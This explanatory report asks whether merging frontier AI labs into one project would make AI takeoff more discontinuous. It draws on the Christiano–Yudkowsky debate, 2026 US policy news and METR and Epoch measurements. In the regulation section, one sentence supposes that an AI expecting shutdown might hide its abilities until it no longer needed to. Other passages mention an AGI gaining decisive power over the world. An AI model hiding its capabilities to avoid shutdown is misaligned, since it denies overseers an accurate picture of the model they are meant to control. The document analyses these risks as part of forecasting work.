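# Would a single AI project make AI takeoff more discontinuous?

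## What do "discontinuous takeoff" and "a single AI project" mean?

AI takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. It is usually taken to start with artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that can do roughly the full range of human intellectual work, though authors define AGI differently. People who study takeoff disagree about how long it will last, and about whether ability will climb through many small improvements or jump far above the earlier trend in a single advance. A takeoff that includes such a jump is called discontinuous.

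Several companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, are competing to build the most capable AI. Some people want to replace that competition with a single national or international project, mostly for security, safety and political control. This might also make takeoff more discontinuous, because competition may help keep each advance small. But the effect is hard to judge without clearer definitions. "Discontinuous" can describe what AI can do or what the public knows about it, and "a single project" combines several changes that could happen separately.

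### Speed and continuity

A takeoff can be very fast without containing a jump. Suppose the ability of the best AI, on some agreed scale, doubles in a year, then again in six months, then in three months, then in six weeks. It has grown sixteenfold in under two years, but if developers made that progress through a long run of slightly better systems, no system was ever much better than the one before it. Slow progress can also contain a large jump. For example, ability might grow by 2% a year for two decades, except for one afternoon when a new method triples it.

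*Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, a page by the research group AI Impacts, defines a discontinuity as a single advance that pushes some measure of progress substantially above what past progress would predict. It measures the size of a discontinuity by how many years of progress at the old rate would have produced the same improvement.

If a score had been rising by *r* points a year and one advance adds *g* points, the jump is *g*/*r* years. If a quantity had been doubling every *d* years and one advance multiplies it by *k*, the jump is *d* × log₂ *k* years. An eightfold increase is three doublings, so it counts as six years if doubling used to take two years, but only eighteen months if doubling used to take six months. The same proportional advance therefore counts as fewer years in a faster-moving field, and a two-year jump in AI could matter much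 more than a ten-year jump in a slower-moving technology.

AI Impacts gives computer chess as an example. In the records of SSDF, a Swedish association that rates chess programs, it finds a discontinuity in 2007 worth a bit over five years of earlier progress. It thinks jumps of more than about ten years are rare in any technology, at least on measures people care about. Its search was unfinished, but it had verified around five such jumps and knew of several other likely cases.

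Any such number depends on how one extends the old trend, and the group says it uses judgment there. If one extends the early, slow part of the accelerating curve above as a straight line, later progress will look like huge jumps, but these disappear if one fits an accelerating curve to the same points. The choice of metric also matters, because a leap is easier in an ability that nobody has been trying to improve. Some people have described AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, as a discontinuity in the ability to play several games with one system. AI Impacts had not checked the claim, but it asked whether anybody had worked on that ability beforehand.

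The first unit of a new product also distorts this measure, because going from zero to one counts as infinitely many years of progress in one step. The group gives a brand of scooter as an example and excludes such cases. The first AGI should be treated the same way. Whether takeoff is discontinuous depends on how much better that system is than the one before it, not on whether somebody agrees to call it AGI.

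An intelligence explosion, in which AI does AI research and each improvement makes the next one easier, could also be fast without being discontinuous. AI Impacts holds that it "would not strictly be a discontinuity", since each step would be only a little faster than the last, but adds that a fast enough loop would look much like one to the people living through it. A merged project could therefore speed up progress overall without adding a jump, or slow the average pace and still produce one.

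A fast, smooth takeoff could be just as bewildering as a jump, but jumps deserve separate attention because two outcomes arguably require a large one, according to AI Impacts. In one, some party gains a decisive strategic advantage, roughly enough superiority to overpower everyone else. In the other, a single deployment of a single system matters more than all the releases before it. People who plan for these outcomes are assuming, explicitly or not, that a large jump is reasonably likely.

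### What AI can do and what outsiders know

The frontier is the most capable AI system that exists at a given time, whether or not its developer has released it. A frontier jump is a jump in what the most capable system can do. A visible jump is a jump in what people outside the developer know AI can do. One can happen without the other, as an invented example shows.

Suppose the best AI score on a test has risen by 10 points a year for a long time and is now 40. One developer is well ahead of everyone else and trains one new model each year, each scoring 10 points higher than the last.

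| | Now | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Best system in existence | 40 | 50 | 60 | 70 |
| Best known score, if the developer announces every model | 40 | 50 | 60 | 70 |
| Best known score, if it announces only the last model | 40 | 40 | 40 | 70 |

The frontier moves in a straight line whatever the developer announces. But if it stays quiet until the third year, outsiders receive three years of progress in one day. (A stubborn observer who kept extending the old line would have guessed 70 correctly. Three years of silence, however, are also what a stalled program looks like from outside.)

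In the reverse case, one training run takes the best system from 40 to 70 overnight, but the developer releases deliberately weakened versions that score 50, then 60, then 70 in successive years. The frontier has jumped by three years of progress, while outsiders see steady improvement.

A frontier jump is a problem first for the developer, whose safety methods worked on the last system and now have to work on a far stronger one. A visible jump is a problem for everyone who has to prepare without inside knowledge, such as regulators, hospitals, banks and other governments. Centralization could increase one kind of jump without affecting the other, and a simple yes or no to this report's title question would hide that difference.

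### Four changes inside one phrase

A single project is one organization that does all frontier AI development in a country, an alliance or the world. Its scope affects how much competition remains. An American project would end competition among American labs but would still compete with Chinese labs.

Moving from several firms to one project can involve four changes within the area the project covers. First, there are fewer developers, so the leader may no longer have a close rival. Second, the project combines the chips, staff and research findings of several companies, so it could run larger experiments than any of them could alone. Third, secrecy may grow, since a state that treats AI as a strategic asset has reasons to hide it. Fourth, one authority may gain the power to slow development or let it proceed at full speed.

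Each of these changes can happen without the others. A government could reduce the number of developers without pooling their resources by closing every lab but one and letting the owners of the closed labs keep their chips to run existing models. An international research center that published all its results would pool resources without secrecy. Firms could each require security clearances for their research and still compete. A regulator could cap the size of every developer's next training run while leaving the firms independent.

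This makes relevant evidence harder to find. Findings about secret programs are of little use for predicting the effects of an open one, as are findings about larger computing budgets when a merger leaves budgets unchanged. The changes may also have opposite effects, since pooled chips make a big step possible but an authority over the pace of development could forbid it.

### The American proposals

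In June 2024, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner published an influential account of a national project in *IV. The Project*, part of his long essay series Situational Awareness. He predicted that some form of government AGI project would exist by 2027 or 2028. He expected the leading labs to merge "voluntarily" (his quotation marks), Congress to appropriate trillions of dollars for chips and power, and a core team of a few hundred researchers to move to a secure location.

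This forecast includes all four changes. The merger reduces the number of developers. The project would pool talent and chips, since Aschenbrenner wanted to "bring together our best scientists, use every GPU we can find" (GPUs are the chips that train and run AI models). For secrecy, researchers would accept extreme vetting, constant monitoring and limits on their freedom to leave, and would work in a SCIF, a facility the government has secured for classified material. The government would be in command, because he thought no chief executive or nonprofit board should control what he expected to be the most powerful military weapon in existence.

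Aschenbrenner's case for a single command bears directly on pace. He argued that private labs might race one another through the period in which AI improves itself, whereas a project with a clear lead could use some of that lead to work on safety. But he also described a scene in which measurements of the newest system look ambiguous, somebody suggests delaying the next training run by three months, and then intelligence reports arrive that China has stolen the model and is racing ahead. An authority over the pace could either delay the run or proceed. Aschenbrenner was not confident that a government project would handle such moments competently, but he thought startups would handle them worse.

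He also did not insist on literal nationalization. The labs might have a relationship with the Pentagon like that of Boeing and Lockheed Martin, or cloud providers, AI labs and the government might form a joint venture. He presented this account mainly as a prediction, and he expected companies to return to private civilian work after the most dangerous period. A single project in his sense is therefore temporary, and it could keep some of the structure of the firms that joined it.

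In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to develop AGI, a reference to the American wartime program that built the atomic bomb. The comparison most clearly suggests pooling resources in a concentrated, publicly funded effort. It doesn't specify whether private labs would have to stop their own work, how much the program would keep secret, or who could slow it down. If OpenAI and Anthropic continued their work alongside a state program, there would be one more developer than before.

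*America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025) examines how such a project might work in practice. Jeremie and Edouard Harris, of the firm Gladstone AI, spent a year on the report and interviewed more than 100 specialists, including lab researchers, former special forces operators and data center designers. They worried most about theft and sabotage, above all by China. They judged that Chinese intelligence had almost certainly penetrated every leading American lab, and they called for a new, fully secure, gigawatt-scale data center.

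Secrecy is thus the central change in their report, parts of which they blacked out. They also wanted an authority over the technology, with safeguards like those in the nuclear chain of command to prevent any one person or group from using it unchecked. The project would decide which abilities to develop, and when, partly by how well its control techniques worked. This would give it some control over pace, though they weighed that against a need for speed. A new data center would concentrate computing power somewhat. They began with the number of developers as an open question, asking whether the government should nationalize the labs or put them on contract. Many of their recommendations do not require a national project.

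The US government may itself have been an outsider. Harris and Harris argued that it did not know what the models in American labs could do, and that the Chinese government might at times know more about OpenAI's progress. A former researcher told them that US officials were not allowed to talk to people at the labs. If that was right, a national project would make the government an insider, while the public, and perhaps foreign spies, could no longer follow the work. An advance that the president already knew about could then look like a sudden jump to voters.

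### Where things stand in December 2026

No merged project exists, and American firms still develop frontier AI separately and in competition. Aschenbrenner expected a merged project to be under way at some point between late 2026 and 2028, a period that has just begun. In 2026, state ownership of AI companies became an ordinary topic in American politics.

Much of that talk concerns money. In June, President Donald Trump planned to meet AI companies about giving Americans equity in them, and Senator Bernie Sanders wanted half, according to Stan (2026) in *Trump eyes public stake in $850bn OpenAI as Sanders wants 50%*. No legal mechanism for the plan existed. In early July, a Reuters story carried by BNN Bloomberg, *OpenAI may hand Trump a 5% stake* (2026), relayed a Financial Times report that OpenAI had discussed giving the government 5% of the company. That stake would have been worth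 about $42.6 billion, according to a news report quoted in Techdirt's *The Party That Screams About The Evils Of Socialism* (2026), a hostile opinion column by Mike Masnick that describes such stakes as nationalization.

A small government stake in an AI company does not create a single AI project in the sense that matters for takeoff. A government that owns 5% of OpenAI has not merged any labs or moved any chips, and it has no obvious power over the size of the next training run. A half share in every firm would matter more, because an owner that large could press them all to slow down or cooperate. There is also organized resistance to going further. R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), by Adam Thierer, places the proposals in a long line of demands for central management or state ownership, which it says arise with every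 major technological revolution.

The bluntest recent call for nationalization comes from the left. In *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, a column of October 30, the national security journalist Spencer Ackerman (2026) argued that a handful of very rich owners should not control what he regards as a weapon of mass destruction. Some readers thought he was proposing a bailout. He replied on November 2, in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (Ackerman, 2026), that the owners should get nothing, unlike the French industrialists whom the state paid handsomely in the nationalizations of the 1980s. The government would use the Defense Production Act, which gives the president powers over private industry for national defense.

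Ackerman's concern is who owns the companies, which is separate from all four changes. A state that seized three labs could keep them as rivals or merge them. He does make a point relevant to visible jumps, that most people cannot see into the labs or tell whether the labs' alarming forecasts are sincere. If he is right, the public already lacks this information while labs compete, and a secretive single project would make the problem worse.

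The Super Intelligence Force, which Trump announced on October 4, 2026, is a task force that coordinates federal policy, although its name sounds more like a single AI project than that of any other federal body. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it with the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the head of the government's personnel office. The name reflects Trump's attempt to rebrand AI as "super intelligence", according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026), an Associated Press story. Xinhua's *Trump announces new federal task force to coordinate AI efforts* (2026) adds that an executive order had just required federal agencies to use the new term.

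The White House AI task force held its first official meeting on October 15, starting a 120-day period that ends in mid-February 2027. Gold (2026), in *White House's AI task force gets to work*, reported that the members adopted a charter and agreed to commission a report on AI risk from the president's science advisers. The report will cover threats to computer systems and vital infrastructure, biological dangers and other uses of AI that can serve both civilian and military ends, and "model control and accountability". The members discussed no new laws or rules, according to a White House account that Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, cites via Bloomberg. Deccan Chronicle's *White House AI Task Force Will Prevent 'Overregulation'* (2026) cites a Wall Street Journal account that the task force's job includes preventing "overregulation".

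The Force therefore does not build AI, merge companies or pool chips. It also has little control over the pace of development. A working group will deal with the accord that AI executives signed at the White House in late September, which calls for stronger internal controls and reviews of models. The accord is voluntary, although Trump has called it "morally binding".

The Force could change what the government knows. Emil Michael, the Pentagon official among its leaders, is to build a system through which labs give early warning of breaches, hacks, jailbreaks (ways of getting around a model's safeguards) and other problems. Stan reports that the task force's leaders told the companies they would not tolerate "delayed notification". If the labs comply, officials will learn sooner about some of what frontier systems do, even though the firms remain separate. But incident reports cover what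 has gone wrong, so a lab could comply in full without disclosing how capable its best unreleased model is.

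## Why would competition keep AI progress continuous?

The best-known argument that competition keeps AI progress continuous is in *Takeoff speeds* (2018) by Paul Christiano, a researcher in AI alignment (the effort to make AI systems do what people intend). In late 2021, Christiano defended it in online chats with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who expects AI to go from modest effects to world-ending ones with little in between. Their debate helps in judging a merged project, though neither was discussing one, because only part of Christiano's argument depends on there being several developers, and Yudkowsky mostly criticized the rest.

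Christiano expects what he calls a slow takeoff, in which world output doubles within some complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. World output now takes about 25 years to double, according to Scott Alexander's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*. A four-year doubling would mean growth of about 19% a year, roughly seven times the present rate. The takeoff is slow only in that it has this intermediate stage. AI would transform the world sooner on this view, because weaker systems would already have large effects before the strongest ones existed. Alexander reports that Christiano gives about a one-in-three chance to a fast takeoff, which would skip the intermediate stage.

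Yudkowsky dislikes the test because he thinks world output could grow at its ordinary few percent a year until the day AI kills everyone. Economic statistics may not reflect what is happening in a lab. His objection to the measure is fair, but the underlying argument doesn't depend on that measure.

### The four premises

One can break the argument into four premises:

1. A slightly weaker system is feasible earlier. If somebody can build an extremely capable AI this year, somebody could have built a somewhat worse one a little before.
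2. The weaker system is worth nearly as much. It would cause growth almost as fast, or give its owner military power almost as great.
3. Once such a system would pay for itself, somebody has the money and the motive to build it.
4. They do build it, so the stronger system is only a small step beyond what already exists.

The slightly weaker system has its own slightly weaker predecessor for the same reasons, and so on back to today's systems. If this holds at every step, frontier AI progresses to AGI and beyond without a large jump in capability.

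The support for the first premise is mostly historical. Most technologies combine many small inventions, and a product that lacks a few of them usually works, only less well. Alexander points out that even the Industrial Revolution looks like a smooth exponential on a chart of British output, and that computers, ships and chess programs also improved gradually. AI Impacts likewise found that large jumps are rare in any technology. This low base rate is a reason to expect continuous progress in AI if one knows nothing else about it, but we can't infer from it whether AI is an exception.

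### Half the money, six months earlier

Suppose a developer can raise $X to train an AGI that could take over the world. Christiano argues that six months earlier, it was almost certainly worthwhile for someone to raise $X/2 to train an AGI that would merely transform the world, because that developer would have collected six months of "absurd profits". He makes a similar argument about military power. If an AGI would give its owner decisive superiority, a rival could have spent less at an earlier date, gained a large military advantage and used it to take the first party's assets.

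The same comparison applies to each earlier system, so a $100 billion system implies a $50 billion one six months before it, a $25 billion one a year before it and a $12.5 billion one eighteen months before it. Christiano did not measure the six-month interval or the halving, but his argument does not depend on those exact figures. It requires only that some cheaper system is already profitable and that the gap between it and the next one is modest.

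Suppose a system that costs $100 billion to build would return $1 trillion, and developers could build a half-size system for $50 billion six months earlier. Whether they would build the smaller system first depends on how much it would return.

| Return on the half-size system | Profit or loss | Does anyone build it? | Step up to the $1 trillion system |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $400 billion | $350 billion profit | Yes | 2.5 times the return |
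| $60 billion | $10 billion profit | Probably | About 17 times the return |
| Nothing | $50 billion loss | No | From nothing to $1 trillion |

The argument works in the first case. A firm that waits for the full-size system gives up $350 billion, and if it has rivals, one of them will take that money. By the time the full-size system appears, the world has already had a system 40% as valuable for six months.

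In the last case, nobody builds the half-size system because they would lose their whole investment. Twenty firms with $50 billion each would reject it for the same reason a single firm would. They might reach the full-size system sooner than a lone developer, since each wants to be first, but its arrival would be just as abrupt.

Premise 2 combines two conditions that the middle case separates. A weaker system only has to cover its costs for somebody to build it, but it must also be close in value to its successor for the next step to be small. A long series of profitable systems could still end in a seventeenfold jump in value, even with plenty of competition throughout.

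### Could a slightly weaker system be nearly worthless?

Yudkowsky thought one could always look back and find precursors to a powerful system, but that they might be useless or might have existed for only an hour.

Yudkowsky's clearest example is the first nuclear reactor, a pile of uranium and graphite built at the University of Chicago. Each atom that splits releases neutrons, which can split more atoms. The multiplication factor, *k*, is the average number of neutrons in one generation for each neutron in the generation before. If *k* is 0.999, a population of neutrons shrinks to about 1/22,000 of its size over 10,000 generations. If *k* is 1.001, a difference of only 0.2 percent, it grows about 22,000-fold. Yudkowsky said that an almost-critical pile did exist before the critical one, but only an hour before.

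He suspects that AI research has a similar threshold. Below it, an AI that tries to improve itself finds a few improvements and runs out. Above it, each improvement leads to more than one further improvement, so they keep multiplying. Premise 1 would then be true but useless, because the weaker system that came slightly earlier would be worth almost nothing by comparison.

Christiano replied that before there is AI that is great at improving AI, there will be AI that is mediocre at it. AI does not have to start this process alone, because human researchers are already improving AI and AI adds to their work. He expected AI's contribution to overtake the human one when the two were about equally fast, with AI taking something like a year to double its impact rather than a few weeks. After that the doublings would shorten. If the final system could improve itself beyond recognition in a day,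 then some system years earlier could have done it in a month, and that earlier system would have taken off instead.

The reactor can also illustrate his side if one adds an outside source of neutrons to represent the human researchers. A pile with *k* below 1 and a source that supplies *S* neutrons per generation settles at a population of *S*/(1 − *k*), which is 10*S* when *k* is 0.9, 100*S* when it is 0.99 and 1,000*S* when it is 0.999. The population rises steeply but continuously as *k* approaches 1, so anyone monitoring the reactor would see it rising. How much warning they got would depend on how quickly the operators were raising *k*.

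Alexander mostly sides with Christiano. In some laboratories, he says, interns do much of the work but still need the professor for certain problems, so a worker can supply two-thirds of a research effort without being able to supply all of it. He thinks Yudkowsky has to assume that AI tools help a little, then further improvements add nothing for a while, and then superintelligence appears. He sees no specific evidence for such a gap. Yudkowsky answers that the in-between stage could exist and still be over in a month. Humans took 10,000 years to go from being poor at improving their own mental tools to being barely able to build AI, which is an instant on an evolutionary timescale.

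The second example, to which Yudkowsky returned often, is our own species. He estimated that chimpanzees have at least 95% of the biological machinery of a human brain, yet they have far less than 10% of our effect on the planet. Alexander adds that the step from rhesus monkey to chimp and the step from chimp to human each multiplied the number of neurons by about four, but only the second led to mathematics and spaceships. AI Impacts lists this among the reasons to expect a jump near AGI, but treats it as evidence of discontinuous progress in the *returns* to intelligence, even if not in intelligence itself, so it mainly challenges premise 2.

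Christiano replies that evolution selected chimps for surviving and reproducing as chimps, not for usefulness, and that technology, science and the accumulation of culture had little to do with their survival and reproduction. An ability that isn't being selected for can stay undeveloped for a long time, then improve very fast once selection for it begins. Alexander compares this to a company that improves its products for years without a sales department, then opens one and goes from almost no sales to millions. AI developers, by contrast, care about usefulness from the start, so they will look early for any simple change that would make their product ten times better.

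This persuaded Alexander to put little weight on the comparison, and it explains why evolution's path may be a bad guide to AI's. It is a weaker objection to Yudkowsky's eventual conclusion from the example, which was about what is possible. Changes to relatively few genes produced a mind that could handle whole fields its ancestors had never met. So there is at least one possible mind design at which a small change produces a large gain in generality. Neither analogy can establish whether AI developers will reach that point before or after years of profitable intermediate systems.

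Both examples reflect a disagreement about how to measure progress. Alexander imagines an AI whose effective IQ triples every year. In the year it goes from 5 to 15, somebody publishes a paper in a minor journal. In the year it goes from 66 to 200, it transforms society. A chart of the growth rate would show no difference between the two years. Yudkowsky complained that people point to a smooth chart like this and then expect smooth consequences. Christiano answered that he would also predict gradual change in consequences, such as the money AI earns or the jobs it does, and that he was sceptical of any important effect that Yudkowsky could not tie to some measure.

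Yudkowsky also expected the decisive system to be a research prototype, far ahead of anything on sale. In his view, the modern economy often blocks improvements. For example, regulators could take years to approve a self-driving car that already works, and designing a vaccine in an hour instead of a day helps little when approval takes most of the time. If so, systems slightly less capable than the decisive one might earn little, however clever they were, and would not attract the investment that premise 3 relies on. The same could happen if a sufficiently devious AI expected its operators to shut it down and hid its abilities until it no longer needed to.

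The half-size system in the example might be able to do $400 billion of work but return nothing because the law forbids people to use it. This objection to premise 2 does not depend on thresholds in the technology.

Christiano doubted that regulation would constrain AI so widely. He listed factories, solar panels, robots, semiconductors, mining equipment and power lines as things AI could improve, and thought it unlikely that every jurisdiction would refuse all of them. He also thought AI could earn a few hundred billion dollars a year by taking over some of what technology companies already spend on research and development. His strongest answer was that a developer can use AI to speed up its own AI research, which requires no outside approval or customers. That gives the developer a reason to build the weaker system even if nothing reaches the market, though the stronger one could still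 arrive as a visible jump.

Yudkowsky also suggested that an AI system might not work until its builders learned one particular technique, as has happened with methods for stabilizing neural network training. Christiano agreed that this happens to individual projects all the time, but he did not expect it at the frontier, because the leading projects have already made the easy improvements and very large ones are hard to find. A new method could still overtake the old one by improving faster, but he bet that people would start using it while it was slightly worse than the old one, not after it had become far better.

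### Which premises depend on the number of developers?

Premise 1 is about the technology and premise 2 is about its value to users, and neither changes when two companies merge. If there is a threshold like the reactor's, or if a nearly finished AGI is worth as little as a nearly critical pile, five competing labs will face the same jump as one merged lab, because competition can't produce intermediate systems that are impossible or that nobody would pay for.

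Premises 3 and 4, by contrast, concern who has money, who notices an opportunity and who acts on it. Suppose the half-size system would return $400 billion, but this is not obvious in advance, and each developer has a 30% chance of recognizing it and finding the funds. A single developer would build the system 30% of the time. With five developers who judge independently, the chance that at least one builds it is 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83%. Real labs read the same papers and hire one another's staff, so their judgments are not independent and the benefit of having several developers is smaller than this. A merged project could also keep some of that benefit by funding several internal teams with different ideas.

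Yudkowsky thought that even a crowded industry could miss the important step. He used the investor Peter Thiel's term "secret" for something valuable that can be known but that few people know. He said Christiano's argument depends on there being no large secrets on the path to AGI, so that several well-funded groups are always working on whatever will be profitable. Yudkowsky thought major inventions often came from areas with too little investment for efforts to overlap. Plenty of money went into transport before the Wright brothers flew, but little of it went into aeroplanes. Similarly, a trillion dollars could be invested in AI with little of it going into the work that leads to AGI.

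Christiano answered that few people were working on aeroplanes at the time of the Wright brothers' first one because it had to get much better before it mattered economically. Where the potential returns are large, he expected investors to fund many approaches early, including unproven ones. He thought that work on anything close to transformative AI would be far more crowded than language modelling was in 2021, when he estimated that language modelling was still a thousand to ten thousand times smaller than the semiconductor industry. This forecast about investors could be wrong even if AI technology improves as smoothly as he believes.

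Yudkowsky and Christiano discussed a small test case, EfficientZero, a 2021 system that learned to play Atari games from far less experience than earlier systems. Yudkowsky first suggested that, if the reported result was true, it plainly contradicted Christiano's view. An outside estimate then put the gain at about fourfold. Christiano thought the two previous years had brought gains of roughly twofold and fourfold, so another fourfold gain was not surprising, especially on a problem that few people were working on. He also noted that researchers at DeepMind seemed to have reached a similar, unpublished result. Yudkowsky conceded the point and agreed that a fourfold gain over two years was ordinary for software. One Atari benchmark is slight evidence about AGI, but the near-simultaneous work at DeepMind fits premise 4's prediction that if one group had skipped the step, another would have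 taken it.

Competition can also weaken premise 3. Suppose four firms each spend $50 billion on the half-size system, then cut prices to win customers until their combined return is only $150 billion. Together they lose $50 billion, though their customers gain a great deal. Yudkowsky made the general point that competing firms can earn much less than the value they create. A firm that foresees a price war might decide not to build the system, whereas a single developer would expect to keep the full $400 billion. Rivals often invest anyway for fear of falling behind, so this probably does not cancel the effect, but the profit motive alone does not always favour having more developers.

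### Would a single well-funded developer also take small steps?

Even if both technical premises hold and one project does all frontier development, that project still has good reasons to build the half-size system. The $350 billion profit would pay for the full-size system three times over. Engineers could also use the half-size run to test whether their methods work before committing twice as much. And if a weaker AI is most valuable for speeding up AI research, skipping it may delay the stronger one.

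The main difference is that a competing firm loses more by skipping the half-size system than a single project does. If the firm goes straight to the $100 billion system, its rivals have a $400 billion market to themselves for six months and can spend the proceeds on chips and staff. A single project also forgoes the income, but nobody else collects it. It might accept that loss if building the half-size system would tie up people and chips and so delay the larger one.

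A state project might be more willing to skip a generation of systems, because with the trillions of dollars that Aschenbrenner expected from Congress, it would not have to sell anything between one system and the next. Its motive to build the weaker systems would come more from the military half of Christiano's argument, which depends on having an opponent. An American project with a close Chinese rival would take a risk by skipping a generation, but a worldwide project would have no rival to exploit the gap.

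In the 2021 chats, Christiano said that AI's usefulness would rise smoothly, with "step sizes determined by arbitrary decisions about when to release something". Competition tends to reduce the effect of any one firm's decision. If one lab skips a generation because its managers are impatient or badly informed, the frontier still moves in small steps as long as another lab doesn't skip it. If there is only one project, its managers' decisions set the step size for everybody.

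A merger would make the size of each step depend much more on the judgment of a few people. They might choose smaller steps than a competitive market would have produced, or much larger ones, so the typical step would not necessarily be larger.

### The exceptions that Christiano accepts

Yudkowsky's favourite example of a jump within AI was AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that defeated one of the world's best Go players in 2016. Alexander agreed that it was a discontinuous improvement on earlier Go programs. Christiano did not deny that there was a jump, but he put it at a few years of progress and thought Yudkowsky was overestimating its size.

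Christiano attributed AlphaGo's result to a change in who was working on Go. Individual programmers had built the previous best programs, and one of the leading ones, Zen, was mostly the work of a single person. Then a large lab took up the problem with a team of about fifteen, by Yudkowsky's count, and Google's specialized chips. Christiano proposed plotting playing strength against research spending as well as against time, and guessed that most reasonable curves would then have roughly predicted the result. On this account, AlphaGo fits his argument because nobody had yet made the intermediate investments.

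The computer Go example is weak evidence about merging labs. The jump came from DeepMind bringing far more resources to a field that had very few, not from absorbing its rivals. Today's frontier labs are already large, so merging them would increase resources by a much smaller factor than the move from a lone programmer to DeepMind did. How much smaller depends on what the merged project pools.

The other exception is a sudden jump in total spending. Christiano said his view would move closer to Yudkowsky's if the world went from having spent $100 billion on AI research and development in its entire history to spending $1 trillion in a single year. In his comparison, a $1 trillion effort follows a $500 billion effort six months earlier and a $250 billion effort a year earlier. If the world had spent only $100 billion in total before the surge, nobody could have made those intermediate investments,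 and the systems they would have produced would not exist.

A merger by itself would not trigger this exception, because it moves existing money into one organization without adding any. A merger that came with a huge government appropriation might. The effect would depend on how much companies were already spending. An extra $900 billion a year would increase spending tenfold if the industry already spent $100 billion a year, but would less than double it if the industry already spent $1 trillion. Private investors could also cause such a surge while every lab remained independent.

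## How smooth has AI progress been while several firms compete?

Christiano's premises imply that each new best system should be only slightly better than the one before, and that no developer should stay far ahead for long. Measurements from 2025 and 2026 mostly fit both predictions. Mathematics fits less well, since AI went from school competitions to the Riemann hypothesis in about sixteen months.

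### Time horizons

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures the frontier in time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that it completes half the time. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the group pays professionals to attempt most of its tasks and averages the times of those who succeed. It then gives each model six tries at every task. Models usually succeed on short tasks and fail on long ones, so METR fits a curve that has this form:

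P(success) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*)

Here *t* is the time a human needs for the task, *b* sets how steeply the success rate falls as tasks get longer, and *h* is the time horizon, the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. If *b* were 1, a model with a two-hour horizon would complete a third of four-hour tasks.

Actual results are less smooth than the curve. Of the tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, OpenAI's GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. The tasks are also tidier than most work, since they are self-contained, mostly about software, and have results that a program can score.

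*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. The older estimates in this table come from ryan_greenblatt (2025), *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*.

| Period | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Long-run average, as of August 2025 | about 210 days | 3.3-fold |
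| 2024 | about 185 days | 3.9-fold |
| January to August 2025 | about 135 days | 6.5-fold |
| November 2026 estimate | about 110 days | 10-fold |

AI progress has sped up a lot, but fast progress can still be smooth. Greenblatt saw no very large jumps in 2025, although several companies had completed training runs much bigger than GPT-4's. He had thought there were reasonable arguments for expecting an eight-hour time horizon by that August, but GPT-5 reached two hours and 17 minutes.

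The steps between record holders that year were small. OpenAI's o3 had a horizon of one hour and 32 minutes and xAI's Grok 4 had one of one hour and 50 minutes, according to *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025). At one doubling every 135 days, Grok 4's lead over o3 equals about five weeks of progress, and GPT-5's lead over Grok 4 about six.

A larger step may have come in early 2026. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of about five hours, and Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, had one of about twelve. At the 2025 rate, that is between five and six months of progress. But Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, warned against taking the twelve-hour figure literally, because METR had few tasks that long and its 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. If the five-hour starting point is exact, the step was worth between eleven days and about sixteen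 months of progress. Sixteen months is a long time in AI, but it is far below the ten-year jumps that AI Impacts considers rare.

In January 2026, METR increased its number of tasks lasting eight hours or longer from 14 to 31 (METR, 2026), but it still had too few long tasks to measure the newest models reliably. When it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. By the summer, it had not published time horizons for Claude Opus 4.7 or GPT-5.5. The time-horizon record is therefore poor for the spring of 2026, when other measures give some reason to suspect a jump.

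Kinniment and colleagues used new, harder tasks, on which the best public models reached up to 27 hours. The old and new tasks are probably not on the same scale, so this figure can't simply be added to the old series. Going from twelve hours in February to 27 in November would imply a doubling time of about eight months, more than twice METR's own estimate.

METR's estimate of how quickly AI time horizons double is more reliable than its estimate of any one model's horizon. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalyzed the data to allow for uncertainty in the human completion times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, while plausible systematic errors could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. He could not test whether METR had recruited stronger people for the harder tasks, which might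 also change the doubling time.

A tenfold increase in time horizon is also harder to achieve at some lengths than at others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally difficult for AI, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours. Leading models had passed that easy range by the spring of 2025, so the later acceleration is not an artifact of it.

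### How far ahead is the leading firm?

Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* combines many benchmarks into one scale, so it can be used to compare developers. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that on October 23, 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shared first place at 169 points, and Google's Gemini 4 Argon had 166. In *dprkay's Shortform*, the LessWrong user dprkay (2026) uses a recent trend of about 29 points a year for Anthropic's models, on a variant of the index that METR used. If that rate applies here, Google was five or six weeks behind the two leaders.

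The firm in first place changes often. *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* (Lee) put GPT-6 Astra two points ahead of Anthropic's best model, a lead of less than a month at the same rate. Opus 5.5 had closed that gap by October 23. In November, two newer models, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, were at the top, according to Hong (2026) in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra...*. On METR's measure, the record passed from OpenAI to xAI, back to OpenAI and then to Anthropic between April and December 2025. METR added Grok 4 and GPT-5 only 17 days apart.

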